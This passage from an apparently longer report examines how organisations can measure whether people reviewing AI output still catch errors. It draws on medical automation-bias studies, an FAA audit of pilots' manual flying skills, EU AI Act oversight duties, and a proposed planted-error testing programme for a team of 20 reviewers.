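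Axon's chief executive said most police agencies didn't want to use this feature. The agencies have few other ways to check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Draft One doesn't keep its original drafts, so a police chief can't count how many of its mistakes officers correct. The EFF also reports that, at least three times, a bug let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

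### People checking AI output

Researchers have begun to test whether people notice faulty AI output, and some of the results are poor. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual mistakes or omitted something important. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts.

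In another 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors trained in AI could consult a chatbot's advice when making diagnoses. For some, the advice included deliberate errors. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% and the others scored 14 percentage points lower. Because both groups had AI advice, the gap measures the harm done by the errors. It doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, although Patel treats it as the result of using AI.

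The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, so the two groups would have looked equally good to anyone who checked only the cases with correct suggestions.

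These figures may not apply to ordinary work. A tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably soon lose its users' trust, so they might check it more carefully than the radiologists did. But errors in a better tool would be rarer and easier to overlook. The experiment also doesn't show how many radiologists lacked the skill to spot a wrong suggestion and how many deferred to it without looking hard enough. The researchers could have tested this by showing them similar cases with no suggestion, and others with a warning that the suggestion might be wrong.

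Specialists seem to have done better in a 2026 trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists working with an AI system called AMIE reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 6.5% of its responses. According to the paper, cardiologists overseeing the system caught most hallucinations, and doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about one. But the researchers hadn't planted these errors, and the 6.5% figure excludes any that the cardiologists missed.

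An organisation can run such a test on its own staff. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. One round would give the organisation a catch rate, but detecting a decline would take at least two. The organisation could keep half of the planted errors secret and use them again the following year, with new ones of similar difficulty. If the catch rate fell on both the old and the new errors, harder new errors would not explain the drop. If it fell only on the new ones, staff might have remembered the old ones from last year's test.

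## Indicators from everyday work and the duty to act on them

Tests with known answers take people away from their work, so most organisations can run them only a few times a year. Between tests, they can look at records they already have, such as how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they change the machine's output. These signals are easy to collect, but each has at least two possible explanations.

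| Signal | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter | People have found a quicker way to check | People have stopped reading | Their catch rate on planted errors |
| Reviewers accept more outputs unchanged | The machine makes fewer mistakes | Reviewers notice fewer of them | An expert's recheck of a random sample of accepted outputs |
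| Reviewers override the machine more often | The machine has got worse and they are catching it | They are overruling correct answers | An expert's verdict on a sample of overrides |
| People consider fewer alternatives | The first suggestion is usually the best | They can no longer think of others | A colleague's alternatives for the same cases, judged blind |
| People spend fewer hours working by hand | They need little practice to stay good | They are losing the skill | Unaided trials |
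| Fewer people can do the task unaided | The organisation has chosen to keep a few specialists | It depends on one person who may leave | A drill with that person absent |

Review time is most useful as an indicator when it is very short. Someone who approves a report in five seconds when it takes two minutes to read hasn't read it. A ten-minute review is harder to interpret, because she may have been reading or away from her desk. It also helps to compare the time spent on easy and hard cases. A reviewer who used to spend four minutes on a routine report and twelve on an unusual one, but now spends four on both, may have stopped noticing which reports are unusual.

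At the hospital that Ehsan and colleagues studied, one oncologist tracked their instant approvals and treated three in a row as a cue to review a case without the AI. This is a sensible personal habit, but an automatic alarm based on the same rule could be a nuisance. A reviewer who sees 40 cases a day in random order and can safely approve 30% of them at a glance will make three instant approvals in a row about once a day.

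Hours of practice are a weak guide to skill. The pilots in Casner's simulator study could mostly still control the aircraft, although many seldom practised. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of how the government oversees cockpit automation, describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. In that study, 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the pilots' average scores when flying with only basic instruments ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the official standard of 4.

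An organisation also can't use job titles to count the people who can work unaided. Going by titles, managers at the Finnish accounting firm would have counted everyone on the fixed-asset team.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

When a reviewer records her own answer before the software shows its answer, the organisation learns how well she works unaided, how far her answer differed from the software's, and whether she then changed her mind. It gets this information every day, even when the software makes no mistakes.

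If an accountant writes down €18,000 and the software calculates €20,000, the gap is €2,000. The firm can plot the average gap each month. Once it has established the right figures, it can also plot the accountant's average error.

Disagreement alone is a poor measure of skill. For example, an insurer's software might recommend paying or refusing each of 1,000 claims, with reviewers recording their own decisions first.

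| Who was right | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 900 | 885 |
| Only the reviewer | 30 | 15 |
| Only the machine | 60 | 75 |
| Neither | 10 | 25 |

In both the first and third years, the reviewers disagree with the machine on 90 claims, and the machine gets 40 claims wrong. But the reviewers reach the right answer by themselves on 30 of those 40 in the first year and on only 15 in the third.

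An expert could detect part of this change by examining just the 90 disagreements. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right whenever they disagree. If the reviewer alone is right b times and the machine alone is right m times in n claims, then:

reviewers' accuracy − machine's accuracy = (b − m) / n

The reviewers are 3 percentage points behind the machine in the first year and 6 points behind in the third. However, the gap would also widen if the machine improved and the reviewers stayed the same. To rule that out, the expert has to find the claims that both got wrong among the 910 on which they agreed. A random sample of 100 agreements would contain about one such claim in the first year and three in the third, too few to show a trend. Planted errors are a better way to check whether the reviewers have got worse.

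Comparing reviewers' first answers with their final decisions helps to distinguish deference from lost skill. If their first answers are as good as ever but they increasingly abandon correct ones after seeing the machine's, they are deferring too much. If their first answers get worse, they have lost skill or are making less effort.

Judging first has drawbacks besides the risk of a careless first answer. It uses up much of the time the machine saves, so an organisation might do it for only one item in twenty, chosen at random. Reviewers who have committed to an answer may also cling to it when it is wrong, which matters because the machine is right in two-thirds of disagreements in the first year of the example.

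The method also suits some kinds of work better than others. Nobody would ask a programmer to write a whole program before looking at the AI's version, but she could first list the cases it must handle. The hospital physicists' weekly bet on what their AI tool would produce was an informal version of the same idea. The bet kept people thinking, but it rewarded them for predicting the tool's output, so someone could win by learning its mistakes.

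### When people work to the indicator

A signal becomes less informative when people's pay or jobs depend on it. If a manager demands at least two minutes on every report, a reviewer can leave the report open for two minutes without reading it. If the manager demands that reviewers override 5% of outputs and only 1% are wrong, they must change 50 outputs in every 1,000 when only ten contain errors, so at least 40 of the changes will be unnecessary. Most of these will probably be harmless rewording, but some could introduce new errors.

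Staff may inflate the figures even without a quota. In a workshop that Ehsan and colleagues held, a dosimetrist said that every documented rejection of the AI's suggestion helped prove the hospital needed them. This gives staff good reason to record real catches carefully, but also an incentive to record trivial ones.

People can distort formal tests as well. A pilot authorised to examine others told the US auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during an evaluation, to avoid making mistakes. So passing didn't prove that a pilot could fly the whole exercise by hand.

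Still, evaluation can direct effort to the right skills. The auditors cite a working group that wanted airlines to assess how well pilots monitor the aircraft, because its members believed pilots would concentrate on the skills they had to demonstrate. This works best when the test closely resembles the skill. For example, a reviewer can easily spend more time on screen without checking anything, but it is much harder for her to catch more new planted errors, without raising more false alarms, unless she gets better at checking or pays more attention.

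### Who should see the results

Collecting these signals means watching people work. A log of every click can make reviewers anxious, discourage them from asking for help and damage their trust in the company. It can do this harm even if nobody uses the log to improve safety, as with the driver recordings that Uber rarely watched.

Ehsan and colleagues tried to limit this downside when they added the record of staff decisions to the planning tool. Clinicians could see the record but managers couldn't, staff could hide their names, and the hospital kept the data separate from its performance figures. Clinicians considered these protections "safe enough".

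People are more likely to be honest with colleagues who can't fire them, and they can learn from each other's corrections. Some staff at the hospital said that seeing colleagues override the AI reminded them that their own quick approvals might be a bad sign. But colleagues usually can't reduce a workload or pay for practice. They may also protect a friend, or all lack the same knowledge.

A manager has the power to fix the problem, but may use the results to decide whom to dismiss. If she sees only what staff volunteer, she will probably hear more about the errors they caught than the ones they missed.

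A reasonable compromise is to give individual results to the reviewer and a trainer, and team results to managers. But if a reviewer repeatedly fails and their mistakes could seriously hurt people, the trainer should tell someone with the authority to take them off that work. The organisation should explain this rule before the first test, so that nobody agrees to be tested thinking their results will always stay private.

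### A regulator without data on manual flying

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to oversee pilots' manual skills without knowing how often pilots used those skills. When the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published its audit in January 2016, senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90% of the time but said no industry-wide analysis existed to confirm this.

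Auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines and found that only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The FAA had urged airlines in 2013 to encourage manual flying, but it hadn't checked whether pilots were doing more of it. Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew.

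The auditors also looked at pilots' ability to supervise the automation. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening to what pilots called out during a flight. Industry experts suggested more direct measures, such as whether pilots noticed a change in the autopilot's settings or a departure from the planned path.

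The inspector general asked the FAA for guidance on how to measure pilots' monitoring and for standards to decide whether pilots got enough chances to maintain their manual skills. The FAA promised guidance on pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. It accepted the recommendation on manual skills and said that its 2013 training rule already dealt with it. The auditors replied that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the rule would give pilots enough practice. They classed both recommendations as unresolved.

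That rule did make training more demanding. According to the FAA's summary, it emphasises manual handling and adds training in monitoring and stall recovery. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The auditors note that the new exercises included a loss of reliable airspeed, the fault that began the Air France 447 accident. They also note that airlines had to test pilots on hand-flown arrivals and departures. But the rule didn't require airlines to evaluate pilots' monitoring.

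Later in 2016, Congress passed *114th Congress Public Law 190*, which contains a section on managing cockpit automation. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Summary of proposed FAA extension to 9/30/16* (2016) describes the section as ordering the FAA to make sure airlines train their pilots properly.

In November 2022, the FAA gave airlines more detailed advice in *Flightpath Management*, which recommends encouraging pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially entire flights. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. It warns that familiar exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill, and suggests unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Airlines can use flight data, test results and surveys to check whether their policies work.

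The FAA lists this guidance as active, but it isn't binding. It is much better advice than airlines had in 2016, and an airline that followed it would know a good deal about its pilots. But airlines could meet the training rules without following it or counting how often their pilots fly by hand.

*Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, attributes 63 of the 270 fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025 (23%) to errors in manual handling or use of the flight controls. The figure doesn't show how many of those pilots had lost a skill, or whether automation was the reason.

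### What the law and professional guidance require

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that supply high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, staying aware of automation bias, and overriding or stopping it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority, support those people, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

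Neither article requires anyone to test whether overseers catch errors, or to check later that they are still competent. Such tests would give an organisation better evidence of competence than a training certificate does. The organisation would need to keep the results for longer than six months, since a decline may take years to appear.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Organisations need to check which dates apply to them, but they should measure their staff's skills before introducing a system, even if the deadline is later. The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk,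 so a company that used AI to analyse its reviewers' clicks could face a second set of duties.

In December 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published more specific advice in a training curriculum by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. It recommends tracking measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after AI is introduced. In an anonymous vote, 92% of the experts consulted agreed. It also says hospitals might consider withdrawing a tool if it has unwanted effects.

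A detection rate measured with the AI on reflects the combined work of doctor and AI, so it could rise while the doctor's own skill fell. Mori and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that hospitals might need a "washout period", during which doctors work without AI. They don't say how long it should last, how often to repeat it or how large a fall should prompt action. Their recommendations rest on expert opinion because they found no suitable prospective studies, and the society says they don't set a legal standard of care.

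Most of the duty to act falls on employers. A reviewer can admit that she is unsure and ask for practice, but her employer sets her workload and the time she has for it, and decides whether she can overrule the machine without being punished for the delay. Suppliers need to keep the machine's original output so that employers can see what reviewers changed. They also need to provide a way to hide the machine's answer until reviewers have made their own judgement. Regulators and professional bodies can agree on common measures and combine results from many organisations.

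### A minimal programme for 20 reviewers

The following programme combines the methods discussed so far and has not been tested. Its numbers are starting points, and a team whose mistakes could kill people would need a stricter version.

Before the automation goes live, the organisation runs it on old cases and lets the reviewers get used to the format. Each reviewer then checks 50 outputs, ten of which contain errors, some made by the automation and others planted. Reviewers get different errors so that one unusually hard error can't distort the team's result. Each reviewer also completes five old cases by hand. At six minutes an output and an hour a case, this takes ten hours per person, or 200 for the team. An organisation that already uses the automation can still take these measurements, but it will detect only declines that happen from then on.

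The team repeats the exercise after three months and then every six months, using new errors of similar difficulty. It adds a round after any major change to the automation. Two rounds a year take 400 hours, or 1.25% of the team's time if each person works 1,600 hours a year. Between rounds, reviewers judge one item in twenty before seeing the machine's answer.

Each round contains 200 errors. If the team caught 180 of them at the start, it should act when it catches 166 or fewer, a fall of seven percentage points. If the true catch rate stayed at 90%, chance alone would produce a fall this large in about 1% of comparisons. If the true rate dropped to 80%, this rule would detect the decline about four times in five. The organisation should also compare false alarms on the 800 correct outputs between rounds.

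Ten errors are too few to judge one reviewer by. Even if all 20 reviewers had a true catch rate of 90%, there would be a 23% chance that at least one caught six or fewer of the ten. Anyone with a low score should take a second, longer test in private before the organisation draws any conclusion.

When the team crosses the threshold, a second reviewer starts checking the riskiest items straight away. The organisation then tests whether people do better when they know errors are present and have more time. If they do, it reduces their workload or redesigns the checking; otherwise, it gives them training and regular practice by hand. If the next round is no better, it stops using the automation for the kinds of case where reviewers miss the most errors.

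One named person should own the programme, with a budget for the 400 hours and the authority to slow the work down. Their pay shouldn't depend on the team's output. A head of quality or internal audit might be suitable, but a production manager with a bonus for cleared reports would lose money whenever she acted on a bad result. The owner should get senior managers to agree in writing to the threshold and the response before the automation goes live, because they will find a slower pace harder to accept once they have promised customers a faster one.
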